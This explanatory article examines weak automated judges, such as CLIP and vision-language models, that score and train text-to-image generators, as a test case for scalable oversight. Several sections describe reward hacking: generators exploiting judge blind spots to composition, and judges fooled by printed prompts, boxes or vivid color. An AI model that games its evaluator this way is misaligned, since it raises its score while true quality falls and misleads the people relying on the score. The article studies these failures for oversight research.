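# Image judges that cannot see composition: a test case for weak verifiers supervising strong generators

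## What does it mean for a weak judge to supervise a strong image generator?

A text-to-image generator is a model that turns a written prompt into a picture. Most current generators start from random noise and clean it up over a few dozen steps, so the same prompt yields a different picture each time the starting noise changes. Not all of these pictures fit the prompt. People can tell which ones do, but they can't check images as fast as a generator makes them, so developers have handed much of the checking to a second model, the judge. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (Ma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the judge a "verifier" and defines it as a function that takes an image, and optionally its prompt, and returns a single score. Other researchers call it a "reward model".

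Developers use that score to choose which image to keep and to retrain the generator, so whatever the judge misses goes unsupervised. Many judges miss composition, meaning how the parts of a scene fit together: which color belongs to which object, who does what to whom, where things stand, and how many there are.

A "weak" judge here is one that lacks one ability its job requires, even if it is large, recent and good at everything else. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares two judges of the same size. One is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) with seven billion parameters. The other is HPSv3, which its developers built by training that same model further on people's choices between pairs of images. The extra training made the model better at predicting which image people prefer,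 raising its accuracy from 56.6% to 66.8%, but worse at judging composition. On Winoground, a test whose captions name the same things in different arrangements, its score fell from 83.4% to 66.9%, where guessing gives 50%.

"Strong" is an equally modest requirement. The generator only has to be able to produce pictures that differ in the property the judge misses, even if it is quite bad at composition.

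### Two uses of a score

The simpler use is best-of-N. A developer draws N images for one prompt, scores each with the judge and keeps the top one. With $c$ for the prompt, $x_1,\dots,x_N$ for the candidates and $r$ for the judge, the selected image is

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x_i \in \{x_1,\dots,x_N\}} r(x_i, c)$$

Best-of-N selection with a judge does not change the generator. *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (2021), which introduced OpenAI's DALL-E, relied on this method. By default, the system produced 512 candidates per caption, and a separate model ranked them by how well they matched the caption. *Is It the Agent or the Retry?* (2026) still describes best-of-N with a judge as the standard baseline in work that trains generators to correct their own output.

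Reward training changes the generator's weights so that its images score higher on average. Su and colleagues write the usual objective as

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,c)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(p_{\theta}\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

$\theta$ stands for the weights, and the first term is the average score over prompts and images. The second term subtracts a penalty for KL divergence, which measures how far the generator's output distribution $p_{\theta}$ has moved from that of a reference model $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the generator before this training. $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

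*Lens* (2026) describes how a generator of the same name was trained with rewards from OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. Each training step uses 48 prompts with grading rubrics and generates 24 images per prompt. A team of people could not grade anywhere near that many images, 1,152 per step, while training is paused.

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) found that best-of-16 used 16.4 times the compute of generating a single image, and this applies to every prompt. Reward training took roughly 2,000 GPU-hours for the generator in that comparison, according to the owner of its code repository, but added no compute per image afterwards. Reward training also changes what the generator makes. Selection, as Ma and colleagues point out, leaves the generator's learned behavior unchanged, so best-of-N can only return images that the generator could already make.

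### A red cube on top of a blue sphere

Suppose the prompt is "a red cube on top of a blue sphere" and the judge is very crude. It looks for something in the image to match each of four words (red, cube, blue, sphere) and returns the fraction it finds. It doesn't check whether the cube is on top of the sphere, or which color goes with which shape. The generator produces four candidates.

| Image | What it shows | Judge's score | True quality |
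|---|---|---|---|
| A | A red cube on top of a blue sphere | 1.0 | 1 |
| B | A blue cube on top of a red sphere (colors swapped) | 1.0 | 0 |
| C | A blue sphere on top of a red cube (positions swapped) | 1.0 | 0 |
| D | A red cube by itself (sphere missing) | 0.5 | 0 |

The judge rejects D, so it would help a generator that often omitted the second object. But it scores A, B and C equally, so best-of-4 on this set returns the right picture only one time in three if it breaks the tie at random. Reward training gives all three the maximum reward, which trains the generator to include both objects and both colors but does not train it to arrange them correctly.

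The third column is the proxy score, which the judge assigns and selection or training pushes up. The last column is true quality, which the judge is meant to measure. The influential *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) makes the same distinction between "proxy" and "gold" scores, but takes its gold score from another reward model. For images, careful human labels can usually measure true quality directly. Researchers call it reward hacking when a generator raises its proxy score by exploiting the judge's errors and true quality falls. Ma and colleagues call the equivalent in search "verifier hacking".

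No one would deploy a judge quite this crude, but CLIP, a very widely used model that OpenAI released in 2021, comes close. It scores how well a caption fits an image, and many image judges build on it. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) tested it on pairs of captions or images with the same parts in different arrangements, such as "red cube and blue sphere" and "blue cube and red sphere". With the image fixed, CLIP scored the correct caption higher 56% of the time on one synthetic dataset, 51% on a second and 50% on a third, so its accuracy on the last two was about chance. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2023) had also found that CLIP could recognize attributes such as color but did no better than chance at matching them to objects.

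A generator built on such a model can have the same problem. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), the DALL-E 2 paper, shows samples for the prompt "a red cube on top of a blue cube". DALL-E 2, which worked from CLIP's internal representation of an image, had more trouble with the colors than GLIDE, a comparable system. The paper suggested that this might be because the representation does not explicitly tie attributes to objects. The next section covers why CLIP-based judges fail.

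### Blind, biased and noisy judges

A judge can be wrong in more than one way, and the differences matter once someone starts optimizing against its score.

The word-matching judge is blind to composition because it gives the same score to images that differ only in composition. If the same judge also adds 0.1 for vivid color, and B happens to be the most vividly colored of the four images, B scores 1.1 and wins every time. This judge is biased, meaning that it systematically favors some outputs for a reason unrelated to the request. A noisy judge makes random errors unrelated to the image's other features. It might average 1.0 for images like A and 0.6 for images like B but miss by up to 0.3 in either direction, so B sometimes scores higher.

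Noise is the least harmful of these faults, because random errors tend to cancel over many images and the average still favors A. A bias does not cancel, so more optimization makes the images glossier. Blindness gives no push in either direction. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) draws nearly the same distinctions for language models, describing weak supervision as "noisy, incomplete, or systematically wrong".

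Real judges have a mix of these faults. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) assembled 202 pairs of images for *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. One image in each pair had a visible defect, such as a warped tennis racket or a duplicated limb, and the other did not. They recorded which image each judge scored higher.

| Judge | Sound image higher | Tie | Defective image higher |
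|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO (object detector) | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM (fine-tuned vision-language model) | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| HPS (trained on human preferences) | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| Aesthetic Score (predicts visual appeal) | 84 | 0 | 118 |

The first two judges are mostly blind to these defects, since they usually give both images the same score. Aesthetic Score gave the defective image the higher score in 58% of pairs, which looks more like a mild bias. HPS is harder to classify. Its scores are fine-grained decimals that never tie exactly, so it would score one image higher even if it were blind to the defects. It scores the defective image higher in about half of the pairs, which is consistent with blindness but also with detecting defects faintly under a lot of noise, and these counts cannot separate the two explanations. HPS also has a clear bias. Hong and colleagues found that a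 generator trained against it drifted toward vivid, over-saturated color.

Some judges do not even receive the prompt. The aesthetic predictor that Ma and colleagues used takes only the image as input, so its scores for pictures A to D would be the same if the prompt had described a horse.

### Why images make a usable test

The wider problem is scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes it as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the example of models that write millions of lines of code too complicated for people to follow, which makes it hard to tell whether the models are doing what their developers intended. Part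 of the solution will probably be to have other AI systems do the checking, and *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) defines the field as weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones.

Supervision by a weak judge is hard to study because if nobody can tell whether an answer is right, nobody can check the judge. Researchers therefore use substitute tasks where someone knows the answers. Bowman and colleagues had non-experts work with a model on questions with known answers, a simplified form of a design called sandwiching. Anthropic used a language model with half a billion parameters to train one with four billion, then compared the result with what the larger model could achieve when trained on correct labels.

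Images offer another stand-in for this problem, and a cheap one, because a person with ordinary eyesight can supply the correct answers. The automatic judge plays the limited supervisor. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) collected "CLIP-blind pairs", images that CLIP represents as nearly identical although they plainly differ, and tested people and vision-language models on 300 simple questions about them, such as whether a dog faces left or right. People answered 95.7% correctly, while most of the models of the time did worse than random guessing.

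Human labels of this kind are also fairly consistent. In Bhatnagar's study, two researchers independently marked images as right or wrong for their prompts and agreed on 98 of 100, so the labels can be used to measure how often an automatic judge fails. One such judge, a vision-language model, passed 34.7% of the wrong images that another vision-language model had picked as the best of 16. It passed 18.8% of the wrong images from a reward-trained generator, where no model had picked among the outputs. The judge was nearly twice as likely to pass mistakes that a similar model had already missed, and without the human labels those mistakes would have counted as successes.

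People cannot settle every case at a glance. A different pair of labelers in the same study agreed on only 93 of 100 images. In a later check of 55 prompts, two labelers disagreed on five, over how to interpret a color or a count.

A larger worry is that human answers may not remain a reliable standard for checking the judges. *Scalable Oversight Across Generative Visual AI* (Lin, 2026), a doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that overseeing visual AI is getting harder because vision-language models now match or surpass most people at the skills being judged. That is plausible for specialized work like describing camera movement in video, for which Lin brought in professional creators. It is much less of a problem for telling whether a cube is on top of a sphere, which almost anyone can do.

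## What can image judges not see, and why?

CLIP has trouble distinguishing a red cube and a blue sphere from a blue cube and a red sphere, partly because of how it computes its score and partly because of what its training rewarded. Judges built on vision-language models work differently and do better, but they still miss many such errors.

### How CLIP scores an image

CLIP consists of two separate networks. The image encoder turns a picture $x$ into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and the text encoder turns a caption $c$ into a vector of the same length. Neither encoder has access to the other's input. The score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is highest when they point in the same direction:

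$$r(x,c)=\frac{f_{\mathrm{image}}(x)\cdot f_{\mathrm{text}}(c)}{\|f_{\mathrm{image}}(x)\|\,\|f_{\mathrm{text}}(c)\|}$$

Such a score could fail to reflect arrangement. Suppose the text encoder gave each word its own vector and added them up. "Red cube and blue sphere" and "blue cube and red sphere" contain the same words, so they would have the same sum, and any picture would score equally with both. Researchers call a model like this a "bag of words". CLIP's text encoder is more complex, but its training did little to reward encoding arrangement.

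OpenAI trained CLIP on batches of images with their captions from the web. For image $x_i$ in a batch of $B$ pairs, the quantity that training pushes down is

$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{e^{r(x_i,c_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}e^{r(x_i,c_j)/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ sets how sharply differences in score count. A mirror-image term does the same for each caption. This loss gets close to zero once the image's own caption scores well above every other caption in the batch. If the image shows a red cube and a blue sphere and the other captions describe dogs, kitchens and football matches, the words alone are enough.

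Arrangement only matters if the batch also contains "blue cube and red sphere". A bag-of-words model would give both captions the same score, so the fraction could not exceed one half and the loss for that image could not fall below $\log 2$, about 0.69. But if only one image in a thousand had such a rival in its batch, the average loss would rise by less than 0.001, so training would do very little to teach the model arrangement.

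Negation poses a similar problem. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) points out that a caption like "An image without a turtle" identifies its own image only if every other image in the batch contains a turtle.

### The 2022 bag-of-words study

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave Like Bags-of-Words*, tested whether CLIP matches images to the words in a caption and ignores their order. They took photographs that people had annotated with objects, attributes and relations, and cropped each one to two objects. Each crop came with a correct caption and a swapped one, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". A model passed if it scored the correct caption higher, so guessing gives 50%. The test had 23,937 cases for relations and 28,748 for attributes.

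CLIP got 56% on spatial relations, 61% on verbs and 62% on attributes. BLIP, another model of the time, got 88% on attributes and 66% on spatial relations but only 56% on verbs, so the weakness varied by model and by property. Many of the swapped captions are absurd, and a model could reject some of them without using the picture. That would tend to inflate the scores, so CLIP's true sensitivity to arrangement may have been even lower.

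This weakness went unnoticed because developers mostly tested these models on retrieval, which means finding the right caption for an image among thousands, or the right image for a caption. Yuksekgonul and colleagues shuffled the words of the captions, and separately cut the images into as many as nine pieces and rearranged them. Most models retrieved almost as well as before. CLIP's training is itself a retrieval task, so the researchers argued that a model can do well in training without learning composition.

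Some direct evidence supports this explanation. CLIP improved after further training on batches that included swapped captions and very similar images. In a later comparison by Koishigarina and colleagues, the retrained version scored 81% on the relations test, against 63% for ordinary CLIP.

### Where the arrangement gets lost

Koishigarina and colleagues, whose near-chance results for CLIP appeared in the previous section, found that CLIP's vectors do record which color belongs to which object, contrary to the natural conclusion from 2022.

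They left CLIP's encoders unchanged and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, for each kind of object. The probe for cubes predicted the cube's color from the vector for a two-object scene. No pairing of color and shape appeared in both training and testing, so a probe could not succeed by memorizing red cubes. On CLEVR, a dataset of simple computer-drawn shapes, the probes were right for 96% of images and practically all captions. On two other synthetic datasets, they were right for 95% and 99% of images, and at least 99% of captions.

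Random guessing among eight colors is right about 12% of the time, which is too low a baseline. A probe can do much better by detecting only which two colors are present, without detecting which object has which. So the researchers also trained encoders to record colors without tying them to objects. Probes on those encoders scored 66% for images and 85% for captions, well below CLIP's results.

How can both vectors contain the information when the score does not? Let $v$ be the image vector, $t$ the vector for the correct caption and $t'$ the vector for the swapped one, all scaled to the same length. The difference between the two scores is

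$$v\cdot t - v\cdot t' = v\cdot(t-t')$$

This can be zero even when $t$ and $t'$ are different, as long as their difference is perpendicular to $v$. The swap changes the text vector, but in a direction that barely affects the match with the image. To correct this, Koishigarina and colleagues multiplied the text vector by a matrix $A$, trained on swapped captions, so that the difference between the two captions' scores became $v\cdot A(t-t')$. Accuracy rose from 58% to 95% on CLEVR test images, and from 53% to 97% and 50% to 94% on the other two datasets.

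The correction helped less with real photographs. On the 2022 tests, it raised accuracy from 63% to 82% for relations, but only from 63% to 69% for attributes. Retraining all of CLIP on swapped captions did little better on attributes, at 71%. A mismatch between the two encoders therefore explains the synthetic results well, but only partly explains the results on photographs.

Scenes with two objects are also an easy case. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measured how much a model's internal representation reveals about which features go together when a scene is crowded. If $O$ lists which combinations of color and shape are present and $Z$ is the representation, their measure is

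$$\beta=\frac{I(O;Z)}{H(O)}=1-\frac{H(O\mid Z)}{H(O)}$$

$H(O)$ is the uncertainty about the objects without the representation, and $H(O\mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the representation is known. So $\beta$ is the share of the uncertainty that the representation removes.

Researchers drew scenes of 18 objects in six colors and six shapes and ran them through DINOv2, a vision model. Its single summary vector for the image removed 48.5% of the uncertainty about which colors went with which shapes. The full set of vectors, one for each small patch of the image, removed 92.2%. CLIP gave similar results on a variant with seven colors and seven shapes. Its summary vector and the average of its patch vectors together yielded 47.7% of this binding information (not counting what follows from knowing which colors and shapes are present), and 56.4% with higher-resolution input.

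The probe study is consistent with this, as accuracy for images fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% with many. Some information remains even in crowded images. With as many as 35 objects, a probe was more than 80% accurate at detecting whether there was one red sphere among green spheres and red cubes, while CLIP's own comparison with captions stayed at chance.

A CLIP-based judge's image vector loses some of the information about how objects are arranged in crowded pictures, and the judge's comparison of that vector with the text fails to use much of what remains. A matrix can repair only the comparison.

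### Swapped pairs and vision-language models

A vision-language model takes in all of an image's patch vectors, rather than a single summary vector, along with the words of the prompt. It can therefore relate the word "red" to a particular part of the picture. As a judge, it can rate an image, answer a question about it, or pick the better of two images.

A model may have the information and still not use it, as Huang and colleagues caution about their probes. *Diagnosing Dense Same-Class Attribute Misbinding in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) studies errors in which a model gives an object the color of a neighbor of the same kind. Cropping the picture to the object had different effects on different models.

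Winoground, which came out in 2022, is the best-known test of this ability. It has 400 groups, each with two pictures and two captions that use the same words in a different order. If $s_{ij}$ is the score for image $i$ with caption $j$, and the correct pairs are 1 with 1 and 2 with 2, the original rule requires four things at once:

$$s_{11}>s_{12},\quad s_{11}>s_{21},\quad s_{22}>s_{12},\quad s_{22}>s_{21}$$

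Random scores pass one group in six. The estimate for people is 85.5%, and for some years the best models were far below it.

Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025) argue in *Test-Time Matching* that this rule understates what models can do. Their alternative only requires the correct pairing to have the higher total, $s_{11}+s_{22}>s_{12}+s_{21}$, which happens half the time with random scores. SigLIP-B16, in the table below, is a newer two-encoder model with the same general design as CLIP. ColorSwap is a similar test that focuses on colors.

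| Test and model | Original rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Winoground, SigLIP-B16 | 10.25% | 67% |
| Winoground, GPT-4.1 | 69.75% | 91.38% |
| ColorSwap, SigLIP-B16 | 30.33% | 88% |
| ColorSwap, GPT-4.1 | 91.08% | 97.42% |

Zhu and colleagues present GPT-4.1's 91.38% as the first Winoground result above the human level. But the human estimate comes from the original scoring rule, and people might also score higher if they only had to find the best overall pairing. Zhu and colleagues reply that a model can always train on the pairings it has found, and would then pass the original rule too. This is fair as a claim about what information the model has.

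The new rule is much less relevant to judging, because it uses the fact that the two pictures and two captions pair off one to one. A judge doing best-of-N has one prompt and several pictures, any number of which may be right. Suppose a model's score for picture $i$ with caption $j$ is $s_{ij}$, and $s_{11}=0.30$, $s_{12}=0.25$, $s_{21}=0.32$ and $s_{22}=0.35$. The correct pairing has the higher total, 0.65 against 0.57, so the model passes under the new rule. But if it had to choose a picture for the first caption, it would wrongly pick the second one, which scores 0.32 against 0.30.

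The original rule isn't quite right for this purpose either, because two of its four conditions compare captions for the same picture, which best-of-N never does. Only the other two matter here, $s_{11}>s_{21}$ and $s_{22}>s_{12}$, and random scores satisfy both a quarter of the time. The Winoground figures for HPSv3 in the previous section have a chance level of 50%, so they can't be compared directly with either GPT-4.1 score.

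None of this explains CLIP's poor results in the 2022 study, because the two rules are identical when there is one picture and two captions, as there was in that study. Winoground also tests more than composition, because some of its items require common sense or knowledge of the world.

GPT-4.1, from April 2025, scored 91% on ColorSwap under the stricter rule. This suggests that strong vision-language models could already match colors to objects in most cases when a test put the two versions side by side. Newer models probably score higher.

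### Small errors in good pictures

In practice, a judge often has to notice one mistake in an otherwise good picture. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan et al., 2026) tests this with FOCUS, a benchmark of over 4,000 cases covering 40 types of change. About half the cases use generated images. For these, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image made pictures from 750 prompts and then edited them to introduce errors, and human annotators checked the results. In one case, the prompt specifies a knife strictly to the right of a basket, and the edit moves it to the left. In others, one banana becomes two, or a matte vase becomes glossy.

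The judges were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5. When a judge scored images one at a time, an error counted as missed if the score stayed the same after the edit. In pairwise comparison, the judge missed the error if it did not clearly prefer the original. When the judge had the original as a reference, it missed the error if it gave the edited image full marks. Some prompts also asked for separate judgments on named aspects, such as accuracy and completeness.

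Khan and colleagues included 519 harmless edits as a control, which did not contradict the prompt and so should not have affected the result. The ranges below cover the four judges and the prompts for each method.

| Scoring method | Errors missed | Harmless edits that affected the result |
|---|---|---|
| One image, overall score | 46–56% | 32–45% |
| One image, named aspects | 32–48% | 40–60% |
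| Two images, overall choice | 32–36% | 65–82% |
| Two images, named aspects | 18–26% | 81–89% |
| One image with a reference | 22–30% | 64–70% |

Image judges missed about half the errors when asked for one overall score, which is probably the simplest way to use them. They missed the fewest when asked to compare two images along named aspects, the method Khan and colleagues recommend.

The methods that missed fewer errors also reacted more often to harmless edits (last column). With the simplest prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its score for 54% of the real errors and for 45% of the harmless edits, so much of the apparent detection may be noise. Asking about several aspects gives the score more chances to change for any reason. In pairwise comparison, the judges tended to pick a winner even when both images were equally good. This does little damage in those cases, but it means that a preference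 for the original is weak evidence that the judge noticed the error.

The judges sometimes mentioned an error in their written explanations but did not reflect it in their scores, so some misses were not failures of perception. This happened especially when a judge scored one image at a time. Taking the explanations into account improved detection only slightly. More reasoning did not reliably help, and in one-image scoring a medium amount worked better than a high amount.

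The study concludes that judges have particular trouble with fine-grained compositional and spatial errors, but it does not report separate rates for spatial, attribute and counting errors. It groups the 86 spatial cases, the 98 attribute cases and the 84 cases with an added or missing object into a broad category called "visual fidelity", which also includes errors such as wrong scale. On average, the judges found errors of physics and cause and effect harder than errors in that category. The benchmark therefore shows that current judges miss many small errors, but not that they are worst at judging composition.

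### Too little weight on the picture, or the wrong kind

A judge can also go wrong by giving the picture too little weight. Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, asked 26 models to grade answers to questions about images on a scale from 1 to 10. They then replaced the image with a plain black one, or with an unrelated one, and measured how far the grade dropped. If $y$ is the grade before the change and $\hat y$ the grade after it, their measure is the average of

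$$\frac{\max(y-\hat y,\,0)}{y-1}$$

Scores run from 0, if a judge's grades do not fall, to 1, if they always fall to the minimum. With a black image, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.91, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.68 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.19. With an unrelated image, Gemini and Claude both scored about 0.96 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.30. GPT-5.1 therefore left most of its grades largely intact when the evidence for them was gone. But it scored 1.0 when the researchers swapped the question, so it did check the answer against the text.

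One could object that no grade makes sense for a black image. Lee and colleagues repeated the test with three of the judges and let them abstain. GPT-5 mini abstained in 17% of cases, and its reliability across all the tests hardly changed.

The "compositional biases" in the study's subtitle concern how a judge combines question, image and answer, not how a scene fits together. Because these judges were grading text, the result may not carry over fully to generated images, where the judge grades the picture itself. It does show that a judge can receive an image and still base its grade mostly on the text, and that strong models differ greatly in how much they do this.

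In *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked at generated images directly and found a different fault. They collected 500 images with human ratings of how well each fitted its prompt. They altered the images in ways that should not have improved the fit, such as brightening them, adding black borders, drawing boxes around objects or printing the prompt across the picture. Eight judges scored both versions.

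Printing the prompt on the image raised every judge's average score in every category of image. For indoor scenes, GPT-4o's average rose from 1.14 to 1.64 with the printed prompt, and to 2.05 with boxes around the objects. GPT-4.1's average rose less, from 1.78 to 1.89 with the printed prompt. Other alterations raised scores less consistently. GPT-4o's average rose in about two thirds of the combinations of alteration and image category, and stayed the same or fell in the rest.

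This failure is a bias rather than an inability to see, and telling the judge to disregard superficial changes barely reduced it. For GPT-4.1-mini, the effect of the printed prompt fell from 5.8% to 5.3%. Pairwise comparison was also vulnerable. In four of the five categories, the altered images overtook rivals that had previously done at least as well.

### Blind spots by type of judge

Nearly all the vision-language models in these studies already have successors, so the results for them may be out of date. The results for CLIP are still relevant because it is a fixed model that developers still build on.

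| Type of judge | What it tends to miss or get wrong | How current the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic predictor | Everything about the prompt, which it never receives | By design, so it does not date |
| Two-encoder model (CLIP) | Which color goes with which object, who does what to whom, where things stand | Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2022; Koishigarina and colleagues, 2025; still applies to CLIP itself |
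| Vision-language model trained on human preferences (HPSv3) | Composition, more often than the model it started from | Su and colleagues, 2026 |
| Vision-language model scoring one image | A third to a half of small errors | Khan and colleagues, April 2026 |
| Vision-language model comparing two images | A fifth to a third of small errors; often picks a winner between equally good images | Khan and colleagues, April 2026 |
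| Vision-language model grading text about an image | A missing or unrelated image, depending heavily on the model | Lee and colleagues, April 2026, on models mostly from 2025 |
| Vision-language model scoring altered images | Rewards printed prompts, boxes and brightness | Hwang and colleagues, 2025, on models since replaced; the size of the effect today is uncertain |

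## What does optimization do to a property the judge cannot see?

Selecting images with a judge that cannot see arrangement at all does not change how often the arrangement is right, unless arrangement is correlated with something the judge does score. If it is, arrangement gets better or worse as a side effect. In theory, the same is true of reward training with a KL penalty. Without the penalty, training can change how often the arrangement is right by any amount, even if there is no such correlation.

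### Selection

For a fixed prompt, we can divide an image into two parts. The symbol $c$ now stands for the image's visible content, meaning everything that affects the judge's score, such as which objects and colors are present and how vivid they are. The arrangement, $z$, does not affect the score. The score is therefore $r(c)$, and $p(z\mid c)$ is how often the generator produces arrangement $z$ among images with content $c$.

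The $N$ images in best-of-N are independent and their scores depend only on their contents, so the contents alone determine which image wins, apart from random tie-breaks. Winning therefore gives no information about an image's arrangement beyond what its content already gave. Averaging over the possible winners,

$$P(z\mid\text{selected})=\sum_c P(c\mid\text{selected})\;p(z\mid c)$$

Selection changes how often each kind of content appears, but among images with the same content, the arrangements are as varied as before.

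Suppose the generator from the cube-and-sphere example produces images like A, B, C and D equally often, so a quarter of its images are correct. The word-matching judge gives full marks to A, B and C, so best-of-N returns an image like D only if all $N$ images are like D. The chance of a correct result is $(1-4^{-N})/3$, which is 25% for one image, 31% for two and 33% for four. The chance rises only because the judge rejects images like D, and it never exceeds one third, the share of correct arrangements among complete images.

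The side effect can also be harmful. Suppose all images are complete, half are vivid and half are muted, and the arrangement is right in 20% of the vivid ones and 40% of the muted ones. The generator is then right 30% of the time overall. At least one of four images will be vivid in 15 cases out of 16, so a judge that rewards vivid color lowers accuracy under best-of-4 to 21%. A judge that rewards muted color raises it to 39%. Neither judge can move accuracy outside the range of 20% to 40%, however many images it scores.

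This reasoning assumes that the arrangement doesn't affect what the judge sees. That assumption is reasonable for a picture, but not for an agent that can choose what to show its judge.

### Reward training

The distribution that maximizes the usual objective for reward training, with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, has a simple form:

$$p^{*}(x)=\frac{1}{W}\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

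The constant $W$ makes the probabilities add up to one. An appendix to *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof. Taking logarithms of this formula gives $r(x)=\beta\left(\log p^{*}(x)-\log p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)+\log W\right)$. Substituting that into the objective cancels the reference model and leaves

$$\beta\log W-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(p\,\|\,p^{*}\right)$$

The first term is fixed, and the second is highest when $p=p^{*}$, where the divergence is zero. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) interprets the formula as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

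A blind judge supplies evidence about content only. Its score is $r(c)$, so the formula becomes

$$p^{*}(c,z)=\frac{1}{W}\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(c)\,e^{r(c)/\beta}\;p_{\mathrm{ref}}(z\mid c)$$

Training does not change the last factor. In the cube example with $\beta=0.1$, training cuts the share of images like D from 25% to 0.2%, but A, B and C remain equally common, so accuracy is again one third.

Splitting the KL divergence into two parts shows what holds the arrangement in place:

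$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathrm{KL}\left(p(c)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(c)\right)+\mathbb{E}_{c}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(p(z\mid c)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(z\mid c)\right)\right]$$

Changing the arrangements for given content increases the last term, and therefore the penalty, but cannot increase the score, so the arrangements remain unchanged at the optimum.

If $\beta=0$, there is no such penalty. A generator gets the maximum score whether it produces only images like A or only images like B. Korbak and Perez point out that maximizing reward alone makes a model collapse to a degenerate distribution, with almost no variety.

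Which arrangement survives then depends on the training method. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyzes GRPO, a common method that draws a group of outputs for the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In the paper's simplified model, which has no KL penalty, when the reward favors several kinds of output equally, the one that was most common at the start takes over. In the cube example, a generator that began with slightly more images like B than like A or C would end up producing only images like B. Training with a blind judge can thus turn a slight tendency to swap colors into a consistent error, even though the judge never scores swapped colors higher.

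The result for $\beta>0$ describes the exact optimum, which real training only approximates. A real generator produces content and arrangement with the same weights, so training that changes one may also change the other. The penalty discourages such side effects but does not rule them out. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* notes that a model can move far from its starting point in directions that affect neither the proxy score nor the gold score.

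### What a correlation is worth

True quality usually depends on some things the judge can see and some it cannot. If the score and true quality both follow a normal distribution, a single number, their correlation $\rho$, determines how much best-of-N helps. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, prove that the average gain in quality is

$$\rho\;\mathbb{E}\left[\max(r_1,\dots,r_N)\right]$$

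with both quantities measured in standard deviations from their averages. The proof resembles the argument about arrangement. Split quality into a part that follows the score and a remainder that is independent of it:

$$q_i=\rho\,r_i+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;e_i$$

The scores alone determine which image wins, so the winner's remainder $e_i$ still averages zero. Selection therefore gains only $\rho$ times the winner's score.

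| Images drawn | Average top score | Gain if ρ = 0.5 | Gain if ρ = 0 | Gain if ρ = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0 | −0.46 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 0 | −0.75 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 0 | −0.97 |

The proxy score rises by the same amount in every case, so a developer cannot tell from it which case applies. With $\rho=-0.3$ and 1,000 images, quality falls below that of about 83% of unselected images. This could happen if, for example, a judge rewards crowded scenes and the generator tends to muddle them.

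A judge with a weak positive correlation also needs many more images. A perfect judge gains 1.54 standard deviations from 10 images, while one with $\rho=0.5$ needs between 500 and 600 for the same gain. Reddy and Karmakar also give a simpler formula for the number required, $N^{1/\rho^2}$, but it holds only for very large $N$ and would give 10,000 here.

Real scores are often far from normal, and then the correlation can be a poor guide to how well a judge selects. In one of Reddy and Karmakar's tests with short computer programs, a judge with a correlation of about 0.50 achieved 0.32 of a perfect judge's result at $N=4096$. Some language-model judges with a correlation of about 0.12 achieved 0.74 of it at $N=32$. These judges were bad at scoring programs in general but fairly good at picking out the best ones, which is all that best-of-N needs. Using a measure based on rankings instead,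 Reddy and Karmakar predicted the language-model judges' results with a median error of about 4%.

The normal model also cannot produce overoptimization. If $\rho$ is positive, more sampling always helps, though by less and less. Reddy and Karmakar did find overoptimization in their smallest experiment, where the task was to find a four-step program that turned given inputs into given outputs. The judge scored each program on which operations it contained and which occurred next to each other, but didn't run it. This made it close to a bag-of-words model for programs. As the number of candidates grew, the judge's score for the winner kept rising, but the winner's true score peaked at around 512 candidates and fell to 0.10 by 2,048. Selecting programs by running them reached a true score of 0.83.

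### Judges that accept or reject

Many judges simply pass or fail each image, and the developer keeps generating images until one passes. Suppose 30% of a generator's images are correct, and the judge accepts 90% of those. The chance that the passing image is correct then depends on how often the judge accepts wrong images.

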